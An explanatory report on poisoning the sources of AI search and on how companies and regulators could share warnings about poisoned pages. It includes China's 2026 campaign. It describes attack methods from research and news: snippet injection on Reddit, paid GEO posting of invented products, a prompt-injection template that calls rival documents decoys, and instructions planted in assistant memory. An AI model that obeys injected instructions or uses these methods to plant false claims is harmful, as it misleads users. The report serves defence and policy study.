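# Sharing information about poisoned sources in AI search

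## How the sources of AI search are poisoned, and what can be shared about it

In AI search, a language model retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them. ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Google's AI answers and the Chinese assistants Doubao and Kimi all offer it. An ordinary search engine gives the user a ranked list of links to compare, whereas AI search gives a finished answer with some sources attached. Source poisoning means planting or altering content so that AI search retrieves it and gives a false, biased or hostile answer. Much of the method comes from generative engine optimisation (GEO), the marketing practice of shaping web content so that AI answers mention or cite it. GEO is legitimate unless the content is deceptive, in which case it is source poisoning.

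Security teams have long warned one another about malicious websites and files, and AI developers and regulators could do the same for poisoned pages. As of October 2026, there is no publicly known industry-wide register of such pages. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) points out that an AI answer can be false because the model made something up or because the retrieved page was false. A register could help only with the second kind of error, because a false page is the only one of these causes that one company can report to another.

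### One question, step by step

Deep-research agents are a form of AI search that runs many searches and writes a long report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked these agents 176 questions, including one about the best Mexican food near Austin, Texas.

The service first rewrites the question into search queries. An agent may send dozens of them, worded differently on each run. An attacker cannot know the queries in advance, but this is weak protection because the same page can come up for different questions. Zhang and colleagues sorted their questions into 11 topics. In each of the three open systems they examined, at least 10 of the topics had a user-written page, such as a Reddit thread, that came up for two or more questions. An attacker can look for such pages by typing likely questions into a search engine.

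In the next step, retrieval, a search engine returns candidate pages, often as snippets of about 25 words, from an index that its crawlers filled earlier. The attacker tries to get a new page into the index or to write on a page that is already there. An indexed page won't necessarily influence the answer. Wang Sheng, a director at People's Daily Online, says in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of paid influence on AI recommendations, that operators clean, sort and weight what they crawl, and that a poor promotional article may end up as noise.

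The service then scores the candidates for relevance and credibility and drops the weaker ones. Attackers try to raise a source's score by changing its wording. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a test of defences against deceptive GEO, cites work by Tamber and Lin in which adding sentences to a relevant passage, or search terms to an irrelevant one, deceived every class of ranking model.

The service chooses its citations from what remains, and it tends to cite the same domains repeatedly. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten services. On the most concentrated service, 20 domains received 70.8 percent of all citations, compared with 20.5 percent on the least concentrated. The team also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with often-cited domains, and found that 15 had only low or medium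 barriers. Liu and colleagues use the term "citation–governance gap" for the situation where the company that decides which domains to cite doesn't control who may publish there.

Last, the model writes the answer. It may cite a page without repeating the page's claim, and a page it doesn't cite may still influence the answer. According to *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), an attacker must get the search to retrieve the content and the model to use it. Both happened in the Austin case. Zhang and colleagues appended a 12-word recommendation for Sol Azteca, a nonexistent restaurant, to the snippet of a Reddit post. The agent's report recommended Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants and cited Reddit for it.

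### Four forms of source poisoning

The most commercial form is planting false pages in bulk. An industry association official told Beijing Youth Daily how GEO vendors work. The vendor picks the AI services and keywords, writes the articles, and places them on paid news sites or self-publishing accounts. It asks the AI the same question before and after, and has done its job if the client's brand appears only in the second answer. This works for both honest and dishonest content, and several Chinese AI services recommended a smart wristband that had been invented.

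Liu and colleagues tested this route on live services. They published articles about a concept they had made up, and 8 of the 10 services cited them within seven days. Placement mattered more than volume. A single article on a platform that a service already favoured had a greater effect than 20 matched posts elsewhere, while 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. They also paid a GEO vendor $14 for 13 posts, which appeared on five platforms in 28 minutes, and one service cited a post within the hour. The conditions were easy for an attacker because nobody else had written about the invented topics, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the method can steer arbitrary answers. Some marketers doubt that it can. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, the agency head Charlie Terry argues that established brands are hard to damage because models draw on many sources at once.

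An attacker can also add a comment to someone else's page. Zhang and colleagues simulated this inside the retrieval step, without touching the live web, by adding about 13 words to the user-written page that came up most often for each topic. One agent, Co-STORM, retrieved the altered page in 60.6 percent of runs and named the invented product or business in 50.6 percent of those, or 30.7 percent of all runs. The overall rates for the other two agents were 37.1 and 21.7 percent. No report named the invented entity unless the agent had retrieved the altered text, so a warning that kept the text out of retrieval would have stopped the attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current commercial services may resist the attack better, but Zhang and colleagues could not test them without polluting real pages. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities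 on medical supplements said that people were already trying this on them, and changed their moderation.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the retrieved content, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes a template for a fake security alert, which labels every document except the attacker's a decoy. This is the easiest form of poisoning to recognise once someone has found it, because few honest pages have reason to contain such instructions, whereas a false review is written to pass as evidence.

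Some assistants also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. A page or link can carry an instruction to add a claim to those notes, such as that a certain company is the most trustworthy in its field. Microsoft has documented this practice as recommendation poisoning. Blocking the page afterwards does not remove the false entry, so the developer or the user has to find and delete it.

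Poisoning of training data is a separate problem, although news reports often use one word for both. The attacker corrupts the data a developer uses to build a model. Guidance from the NSA (2025) and five partner agencies describes two methods. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired domain to which a training dataset still points and replaces the content, at a cost of as little as $60 for one well-known dataset. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the false text enters the download before volunteers can correct it. The effect on the model remains after the page is gone and may carry over to later models built on it, whereas removing planted pages and comments from the search index is normally enough. Poisoned search results can also become training data. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information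 and Communications Technology, a state research institute, warned in Beijing Youth Daily of a "synthetic consensus", in which models retrieve machine-written articles, repeat them, and are later trained on the repetitions. A poisoned page that stays online for long may therefore still affect models after it is deleted.

### The parts of an information-sharing arrangement

An information-sharing arrangement is a standing agreement on who may exchange which threat information, through what channel and for what use. For poisoned pages, the members could be AI search companies, the publishing platforms they cite, and a regulator. The citation–governance gap is a reason to include the platforms, because an AI company can ignore a Reddit comment but only Reddit and its moderators can remove it. Members send reports to a hub, which passes them on. In many industries the hub is an information sharing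 and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body for one sector. The members exchange indicators, which are data that identify a threat, in a common format and under rules that limit who may see them.

The last part is the action that members expect a recipient to take. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains that in network security a recipient may log an indicator, monitor for it, or block it. An AI search service could also demote a page or refuse to rely on it as the only source. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the handbook of the US standards institute, advises organisations to settle such terms before an incident and to provide a way of retracting wrong entries. Retraction would matter a good deal in AI search, because a thread becomes harmless again once a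 moderator deletes a planted comment. An old warning about the thread is then a false positive, meaning that it wrongly marks a harmless source as poisoned.

The best-known handling rules are the Traffic Light Protocol. A British government body devised it in 1999, as Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* recounts, and FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, has maintained it as a standard since 2015. The sender puts one of four labels on the information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them as follows:

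- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER allows recipients to tell those who need to know within their own organisation and among its clients. The variant TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's community, though never through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Anyone who wants to pass the information further must ask the sender. (Paine and colleagues print the two amber definitions the wrong way round.) The labels would need some adapting for AI search. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, which does not obviously cover the customers of an AI search company. No label can keep everything secret, because GEO vendors keep asking the AI their test questions and will soon notice when a page drops out of the answers.

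Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard machine-readable format for describing indicators and their context. Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is a protocol for sending these descriptions between organisations' systems as a feed.

### What a warning can contain

Security analysts use the Pyramid of Pain to rank indicators by how much trouble an attacker has in changing them. In Paine and colleagues' version, the fingerprint of a single malicious file is at the bottom. It is precise, but the attacker can evade it with a trivial change to the file. Network addresses and domain names come higher, followed by tools. At the top is the attacker's whole way of working, which is painful to change but also hard for defenders to identify. Applied to poisoned web pages, the ranking looks roughly like this.

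| Indicator | How an attacker escapes it | Main drawback for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Posts the same text at another address | Covers one page |
| Domain | Registers a new domain or moves to another platform | On a shared platform, also hits every honest page |
| Account | Opens or buys another account | AI search companies see little of the account behind a post |
| Text fingerprint | Rewords the text | Can match honest quotations of the text |
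| Campaign: the pages, accounts and phrases that serve one aim | Rebuilds the whole set | Takes an investigation to establish |
| Technique | Finds another way into the answers | Too general to block by itself |

Attackers can escape the lower rungs cheaply, as the 13 posts for $14 suggest. The domain is a difficult rung to use because so much poisoning happens on platforms that the attacker does not own. Zhang and colleagues tried blocking eight such platforms, including Reddit and Wikipedia. Co-STORM's sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, while its score for report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. This did not reassure them much, because the scoring was poor at detecting the loss of ordinary users' first-hand experience.

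Text fingerprints may have more promise. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if one character changes, but Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe similarity hashing, which gives nearly identical items nearly identical codes. They discuss it for model files and datasets, and leave the testing of new AI-specific indicators to future work. It is unclear how well similarity hashing would work on articles that a language model can rewrite in seconds.

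Even the fragile indicators are worth sharing. Paine and colleagues note that attackers do not always change them, and that a defender who ignores a known one misses an easy chance to detect an attack. Broader indicators, such as descriptions of attacker groups and their methods, last longer but are scarce. In January 2023, the open exchange AlienVault held about 2.9 million web addresses and 65 million domain names, but only 631 such descriptions.

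### Why a poisoned page is harder to label than malware

An analyst can run a suspicious file in isolation and watch what it does. The result is not always clear, but it does not depend on anyone's opinion. A planted page often does nothing except make a false claim, so identifying it requires someone who knows the truth about the blood-pressure monitor or the restaurant. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor quoted by Beijing Youth Daily, proposes a single test for poison, which is whether the content contains untrue information. This test works for a product that does not exist, but it helps much less with a paid opinion that one brand is better than another. Digiday also notes that it is hard to tell a smear paid for by a rival from an honest bad review.

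Sometimes no single page is objectionable. Lian Yunbo describes sets of articles that would each pass as ordinary promotion but together fill the answer to one question. He says poisoning is also hard to prove, because the AI's answer may be wrong today and normal tomorrow.

Automatic detection does not yet reliably catch poisoned sources. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors that measure how predictable a text is to a language model, a standard defence against older, garbled forms of poisoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.615 and 0.675. The poisoned snippets were more fluent than the genuine posts, so a filter for odd-looking text would have removed the genuine posts. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a poisoned report differed very little from its clean version. A purpose-built classifier would need labelled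 examples of poisoned and honest posts, and no such collection exists. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having a language model check every retrieved page would raise the cost by 33 to 61 percent. Each service would have to pay that separately.

The effort that checking takes is a reason to share the results, provided that recipients can judge them. Paine and colleagues observe that an indicator without context is of little use even for malware. A warning about a poisoned page consists mostly of context: which claim is false and on what evidence, which other pages belong to the set, and which question produced the bad answer on which date.

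## Whether different AI search services are exposed to the same pages

A warning about a poisoned page is useful only to a service that would otherwise have retrieved that page. For most ordinary questions, AI search services cite very different pages, so a second service is unlikely to retrieve the same poisoned page. Planted material about an obscure or invented subject is more likely to appear in several services.

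### Overlap on ordinary questions

Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources that two services share by the number of different sources that either cites. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). Liu and colleagues asked ten services the same 120 questions in March 2026, and the answers cited 6,356 different domains. They compared the 20 domains that each service cited most. Pairs of services averaged 0.201, roughly the score for two services that share 7 of their 20 domains. Extending the lists to 50 domains lowered the average to 0.161.

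Language and ownership explain part of this. Google AI and Grok shared eight of their top ten domains, and DeepSeek and Qwen shared six, but pairs of one English-language and one Chinese service had less in common. Some Chinese assistants also cite their owners' websites disproportionately often. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, gave Baidu's domains 24.4 percent of its citations, 13.7 times the share those domains received on the other services. Doubao favoured the domains of its owner, ByteDance, almost as heavily. A domain's total citations therefore don't reliably show how many services cite it. Reddit received 572 citations from only four services, while the Chinese shopping site SMZDM received 268 from all ten.

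Two services can also cite the same domain without citing the same page. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for the same questions on one day in June 2026. The average overlap score was 0.0265 for domains and 0.0079 for pages. In 84.9 percent of the comparisons, the two services had no page in common. Tannenbaum, who works for a GEO company, used only 15 questions, all about software for tracking visibility in AI search, so the exact figures may not hold for other subjects.

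A larger audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos's *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), also found little overlap between services. It counted 26,266 different sources across ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. The counts for the four services add up to 27,264, so at most 998 sources, or just under 4 percent, can have appeared on more than one service. Chinese and Western services overlap little even when working in the same language. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that the two companies' services shared 103 of 3,183 domains when both were working in Chinese.

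AI search services can draw on different pages even when they have the same owner or use the same search engine. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google's AI Overviews share on average only 18 percent of their sources with its ordinary results, and even less with Gemini. The three research agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked all searched Google through the same interface, but each worded its own queries, and any two of them shared only 12 to 20 percent of the user-written pages that came up repeatedly.

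These figures probably understate how many services a poisoned page could affect. Outsiders usually see only the pages a service cites, and it may retrieve others. Citations also change quickly. In Tannenbaum's data, one service's citations for the same question on consecutive days scored only 0.33, so a page that is not cited today may well be cited tomorrow. The most important figure for a warning is the chance that a second service retrieves a particular page at some point while the page is online, and none of these studies measured it.

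### Planted pages on little-covered subjects

The best evidence on planted pages comes from an invented concept that Liu and colleagues called the Cactus Gravity Protocol. They credited it with a 94.7 percent reduction in cavitation in fuel tanks, citing a white paper from an institute that does not exist, and published articles about it on nine platforms that the AI services often cited. In the first week, eight of the ten services cited at least one of the articles, while DeepSeek and Qwen cited none. Because the articles were spread across nine platforms, the eight services may not have cited the same one. They certainly shared only the source of the false claim, so a warning that gave one address might have missed most of the exposure.

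A follow-up experiment shows more clearly that different services cite the same planted pages. The team made up ten more subjects, including a snack shop and a bookstore, and published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. The number of services that cited at least one of a subject's three posts ranged from zero to eight, with an average of 4.9. For eight of the ten subjects, four or more services cited at least one of the three posts, so at least two services must have cited the same post. If one of them had reported that post's address, the report would have been relevant to at least one other service.

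The team's articles reached fewer services on a topic that people had already written about. Only three of the ten services cited its articles on whether AI will replace junior programmers. After first citing one, a service did so in 18.8 percent of its answers, compared with 62.9 percent for the invented concept. Novelty cannot fully explain the difference, because articles about an invented keyboard also reached only three services. Liu and colleagues note that their topics differed in several ways.

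Still, it makes sense that services converge on the same pages when there are few to choose from. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which covers 1,000 questions asking for rankings, reports that AI services rely on concentrated, shared sources for niche subjects. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, on Schneier on Security, describes a well-known hoax in which a journalist published a made-up ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating it within about a day. The hoax fits the pattern because few other pages could have competed for that question.

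Attackers can also target a single service. The vendor that sold Liu and colleagues 13 posts for $14 first asked which AI services they wanted to target, and offered to post by platform. The team chose its cheapest option for the Chinese web. The posts described an invented imaging technique, and Doubao cited the copy on Sohu. The team made only one purchase and checked the results for only an hour, so other services may have picked up the posts later. Still, the purchase suggests that some customers will pay to influence only one assistant.

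Exposure also varies by type of source. When Zhang and colleagues put their 176 questions to two commercial research agents, user-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. On that evidence, a warning about a Reddit thread would have been much more useful to Google than to OpenAI. However, Zhang and colleagues could not see which pages either agent retrieved but did not cite.

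Services exposed to the same material may start citing it at different times. Doubao cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol one day after publication, while citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly over days three to five. A quick warning from Doubao could have reached the other two services before most of their users saw the claim.

Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing the ones about the concept until the experiment ended four days later. Qwen had cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, and Yuanbao and Doubao cited them afterwards. Recipients of a warning therefore have reason to act on it even if the page is gone, because their own systems may still hold a copy.

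### How the same material leads to different answers

Retrieving a poisoned page does not always lead to a false answer. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, planted conflicting stories about a brand it had invented and also gave the brand an official FAQ page. Perplexity and Grok repeated the false stories as fact. ChatGPT mostly relied on the FAQ. Claude found none of the material and kept answering that the brand did not exist. A warning would have been most useful to Perplexity and Grok, and Claude's developer would have had nothing to remove.

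Lasso Security, an AI security company, ran a larger test with a more dangerous claim. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company's researchers built a website of gluten-free recipes that claimed colloidal silver could heal coeliac disease. They tried 24 GEO techniques on five models in 5,525 runs. The most effective was surrounding the site with fake editorial articles that repeated the claim. Combined with a list format, this led Llama-4-Maverick to promote the false cure in 98 percent of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 84 percent. Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted. The researchers used no hidden code or prompt injection, according to CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with one of them.

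This is a vendor's finding, and the 98 percent is for the best technique against the weakest model. The contrast between models is more informative than that figure. Grok resisted the false cure but accepted the stories about Ahrefs' invented brand. Once it had found Liu and colleagues' invented concept, it cited the concept in 30 of 32 answers. One possible reason is that a model's training data covers enough medicine to contradict the cure but contains nothing about a newly invented brand. A service that resists one attack may therefore still need warnings about others.

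*Counter-GEO-Bench* allows a fairer comparison because every model received the same material. For each of 247 questions, the test gave a retrieval system and three openly available models five web pages, one of which contained a false claim. The attack fully succeeded on all three models for only 17.2 percent of the questions, while the models' results differed for 55.2 percent.

Even a single service gives different answers to the same question. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions 50 times each, for users in Germany and again for users in the United States. Two answers from the same service to the same question listed different items first 32 percent of the time. Answers from different services differed more. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini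 named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it.

A developer that receives a warning and asks the reported question only once may therefore wrongly conclude that its service is unaffected. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, 32.2 percent of answers contained one of the planted details after a service had first cited the invented concept. At about that rate, a single check misses the false claim two times out of three, and a developer needs eight independent checks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the claim appears in one answer in ten, the developer needs 29 checks.

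### What a service can detect alone

Sharing would matter less if each service could filter out poisoned pages by itself. *Counter-GEO-Bench* gives little reason to expect this from current general-purpose guardrails, which are programs that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. The paper's attack success rate counts a hedged false answer as half a success.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Errors on harmless material |
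|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | None |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0%, not a statistically significant change | Flagged 0.4% of passages from unaltered pages |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | Flagged 0.7% of passages from unaltered pages |
| NeMo Self-Check (Nvidia) | 51.1%, on two of the three models | Refused 98.4% of harmless questions on the third model |
| C-GEO Guard, built for the test | 29.2% | Flagged 2.3% of passages from unaltered pages and 2.2% from honestly optimised ones |

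The first two guardrails look for harmful or prohibited content, which a fluent article with a wrong fact doesn't contain. NeMo Self-Check checks whether the answer agrees with the retrieved pages, which doesn't help when the pages themselves are false. The purpose-built detector was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive rewrites of the same page, and it did much better. Its advantage shrank when another model wrote the false pages from independent instructions. In that case, it cut the attack success rate from 50.6 to 34.4 percent. The test included neither commercial AI search products nor attackers who know about the detector and write to evade it.

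A filter can also make answers worse. With one model, Granite Guardian worsened the answers to 74 questions and improved the answers to 57. It sometimes removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim, leaving the false claim unopposed. The same could happen if a shared warning wrongly listed an honest page.

False positives are the main reason not to share a detector's raw output. Suppose one retrieved passage in 1,000 is poisoned. Among 100,000 passages, 100 would be poisoned, and a detector with a 2.3 percent error rate would flag about 2,300 harmless ones. Even if it caught all 100, about 23 of every 24 flags would be wrong. Somebody has to check each flag before it becomes a warning, and sharing unchecked flags with other companies would spread the errors.

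The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried on their simulated attacks did not solve the problem either. They write that none of them stopped the attack without degrading the output, which slightly overstates their results, since blocking community sites hardly changed the quality score.

### How much sooner a pool could find a page

To illustrate what sharing could add when services see the same page, suppose that each exposed service takes an average of 20 days to discover a poisoned page. This figure is assumed, not measured. Suppose also that a service that hasn't yet found the page has the same chance of finding it each day, however long the page has been up. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that one service still hasn't found the page after *t* days is e^(−t/20).

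If *m* exposed services search independently, the chance that none of them has found the page after *t* days is (e^(−t/20))^*m*, or e^(−mt/20). The time until the first service finds it is again exponentially distributed, with an average of 20/*m* days. If that service warns the others at once, they all know about the page by then.

| Exposed services | Average time to first detection | Chance of detection within a week |
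|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 30% |
| 2 | 10 days | 50% |
| 5 | 4 days | 83% |
| 8 | 2.5 days | 94% |

How soon a pool finds a poisoned page depends on the number of services exposed to it (*m*), which may be much smaller than the number of members in the pool. Liu and colleagues' invented concept reached eight services, and the average in their follow-up was close to five. For a typical page on a subject that many pages cover, the overlap studies suggest that *m* will often be one. A pool of ten companies would then find the page no sooner than the exposed company would have alone.

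The calculation is also optimistic about the larger pools because it assumes that all eight services are exposed from the first day. In practice, the first citations appeared from one day to more than five days after publication, a delay comparable to the 2.5 days in the table. Confirming a report adds more time.

The most doubtful assumption is that services detect poisoned pages independently. Services that use the same kind of filter will miss the same pages, and in *Counter-GEO-Bench* both Granite Guardian and Llama Guard flagged less than 1 percent of the passages when a poisoned page was present. Suppose that three poisoned pages in ten escape every member's checks and are discovered only when an outsider complains, after 60 days on average. A service on its own then takes 32 days on average to discover a poisoned page (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60), and a pool of eight takes 19.75 days (0.7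 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 60). Pooling therefore makes discovery less than twice as fast, rather than eight times as fast.

Adding a member that looks for poisoned pages by a different method would help a pool with this problem more than adding another AI company with the same filter. Publishing platforms are good candidates because they can see the accounts behind the posts. So are companies and patients' groups concerned with the subjects of the false pages, because they can recognise a false claim that a filter would let through.

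### What is worth sharing

Services often reach the same false claim through different pages, so a warning should centre on the claim. Liu and colleagues traced their material across ten services by looking for invented names, such as that of the nonexistent institute, and exact figures. A recipient could search its own index for such details and find copies that the sender never saw. An attacker can easily reword an article, but a paid promotion still has to name the client's product. A match should prompt a check rather than an automatic block, because articles that expose a false claim also repeat it, and many promoted brands are real.

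Page addresses are still worth including because they take almost no effort to send. They are most likely to help when the subject is obscure and the recipient works in the same language. The sender should list every page it has found in the campaign, and recipients should report back any others, because each service encounters only some of the pages. A whole domain is a useful indicator only if the attacker owns it, because blocking a shared platform would do the most harm to the recipients that cite it most.

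A warning should state the question, the date, and how many of the sender's attempts produced the false answer. Recipients can then estimate how many times they need to repeat the question before they can rule out a problem.

Posting patterns on publishing platforms may reveal a campaign before any AI service cites its articles. The accounts that posted the $14 articles had previously written about unrelated kinds of business. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for similar abrupt changes of subject, near-identical posts on several platforms, and posts published within minutes of each other. Honest marketing can produce the same patterns. Liu and colleagues did not test how many campaigns these signals would catch or how many harmless accounts they would flag.

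## China's joint campaign against AI data poisoning

In 2026 China's internet regulator ran a four-month national campaign against the misuse of AI and named "AI data poisoning" as one of its targets. The campaign followed a television programme about a wristband that did not exist. The public and the platforms reported problems to the regulator, which told platforms what to fix. No published account describes a way for one AI company to send another the address of a poisoned page.

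### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every year on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, China Central Television (CCTV) broadcasts investigations of companies that cheat consumers. One of its subjects in 2026 was GEO. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”* carries CCTV's transcript. A man from the industry bought a program called the Liqing GEO optimisation system on a shopping site and made up a smart wristband called Apollo-9. He typed in its features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-grade battery life". The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake user feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry.

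The software then posted two of the articles to accounts that the insider had prepared. Two hours later he asked one AI model what the Apollo-9 wristband was like. The model praised the wristband's health monitoring, repeated the invented technical terms and recommended it to older users and health enthusiasts. The model's source was one of the articles from that morning.

Over three days the insider posted 11 more articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". This time he asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product, and two models placed Apollo-9 high on their lists. CCTV did not name any of the models.

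The answer to the general question is more worrying, because the 13 articles had to compete with plenty of honest pages about real wristbands. However, the transcript does not record how many models he asked or how many times, so it does not show how often the trick works. Some later accounts also make it look faster than it was. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) merges the two tests into one, reporting that two models recommended the wristband within hours of more than a dozen articles being published.

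One vendor told CCTV's reporters that he had served more than 200 clients in a year and claimed he could get a client into the top three on any AI platform, though he had to keep publishing because the algorithms changed every week. Li, who runs the company behind the Liqing software, told them that everybody in GEO was now "poisoning" and that a client could also pay to smear a rival. He said that phone makers compete for five to ten places in an AI answer, and that spending a few million yuan on poisoning is cheap compared with the hundred million or more that each may spend on advertising.

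According to Cheng, ByteDance said that its assistant Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement does not rule out false answers from Qwen, because even sound reasoning can produce a false answer if it relies on a false page.

*深度丨可信GEO的破局之道* (Xiao, 2026), a Hunan Daily article on trustworthy GEO, reports that some models were still recommending the wristband 12 hours after the broadcast. Xiao does not name the models or give a source. If this is right, a prime-time warning about a product with a unique name did not get every service to correct its answers overnight. A confidential message between companies might not have worked better. It could have listed the 13 addresses, which the broadcast did not, but someone at each company would still have had to act on it.

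### From the broadcast to the campaign

On 21 April the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about AI poisoning on its WeChat account, United Daily News reported. The ministry defines data poisoning as adding malicious data disguised as normal samples to a model's training data, according to CCTV. Its examples go beyond this definition to include false reviews and comparisons that GEO tools spread across the web and that models pick up during retrieval. In Chinese official usage, "AI data poisoning" therefore covers both source poisoning and training data poisoning.

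The ministry described a partly cross-border supply chain that runs from software development and account registration to mass posting and the manipulation of rankings. It warned that hostile foreign forces could use GEO to spread political rumours and attack the Communist Party and the government. CCTV's report mentions no actual case and gives no page, account or phrase that an AI company could search for. In the terms of the Pyramid of Pain, the ministry described a technique but no indicators. It asked AI operators to check where their data comes from and keep it traceable, and asked consumers to report suspicious recommendations.

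The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced its campaign on 30 April. Officials would remove illegal content and punish accounts and platforms that broke the rules, according to AsiaOne's Reuters report, *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse*. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven problems for each of two phases. The first phase, on AI services, targeted unregistered models, weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning, missing labels on AI-generated content, illegal uses of AI and poorly managed open-source models. The second, on content, targeted problems such as false information, impersonation, material harmful to minors and networks of fake commenters.

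Poisoning was one of the campaign's 14 targets. Other authorities were also interested in the problem. In January, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices advertising, had already made AI-generated advertisements a priority for the year.

### Who reports to whom

Joint prevention and control (*lianfang liankong*) is the Chinese policy term for coordinated action by several authorities and firms against one threat. The Cyberspace Administration's notice of 6 July 2026, on the results of the first phase, describes such an arrangement and mentions a "linked" working mechanism, but does not use the term.

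Public complaints go to the Administration's reporting centre, which opened a special section for AI in June. People can reach it through the hotline 12377, a website, an app, Weibo or WeChat. The section accepts complaints in the campaign's 14 categories, so a user who suspects poisoning can report it as such rather than as general false information.

Local offices of the Administration supervise the companies in their area, and each organised the work differently. The Beijing office combined platforms' checks of their own services, routine inspections, technical screening and the verification of tips. Jiangsu opened its own reporting window for five kinds of violation, including data poisoning. Guangdong brought several departments together and used technical inspections, human review, site visits and formal summonses. Shanghai set different requirements for different types of platform.

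Zhejiang's work was the most relevant to AI search. Its office had companies improve how their systems judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a repaired fault has not come back. These tests suit poisoned answers because those answers disappear and reappear. The July notice does not list the questions the companies tested or the results.

Companies also have a standing legal duty to report. Dong, writing in 21st Century Business Herald, quotes two articles of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Article 7 requires providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of their training data. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, and report it to the authorities. Providers must therefore share information only with the authorities, and only when the content is illegal.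 Illegality is clear enough for an invented product but much less clear for a paid article that flatters a real one.

Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer whom Dong interviewed, thinks an AI platform would not normally be liable if it had passively picked up information it could not recognise as false and acted promptly on a complaint. A platform that ignored obvious signs, such as a sudden surge of articles about one product, would share liability for the additional harm. On this view, a warning matters legally because a company that has received one can no longer claim it did not know.

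The platforms have detection methods and data that they could share. According to the July notice, Alibaba compares digital fingerprints and intercepts keywords, and DeepSeek detects anomalies when it collects and prepares data. In the second phase, according to the Administration's notice of 2 September 2026, large platforms such as Douyin, Weibo and Baidu kept expanding their libraries of faces, voiceprints and samples of prohibited content. Neither notice says that companies exchange these collections. The Guangdong office called the major platforms to a working meeting, where they might have shared information, but the notice mentions only orders to individual apps to correct their faults.

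The public notices also cannot serve as a warning feed. The September notice shows readers what kind of behaviour is risky by giving examples of accounts that platforms had punished. But it replaces part of each name with asterisks, so other platforms cannot look up the accounts.

Chen and Zhu (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that removing the original article is not enough, because reposts, cached copies and later AI citations can keep the false claim in circulation. They want the company behind the articles to contact the platforms concerned, and each platform and AI provider to deal with the copies under its own control. Repeated tests would then show whether the correction had worked. They list cooperation on evidence across platforms among the matters China still has to work out.

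### The precedent in software vulnerabilities

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report another kind of threat information, security flaws in their software and hardware. Under the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products, a company that learns of a flaw in its product has two days to report it to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The platform forwards the reports to the national emergency response centre and to a notification centre under the police ministry. The rules forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

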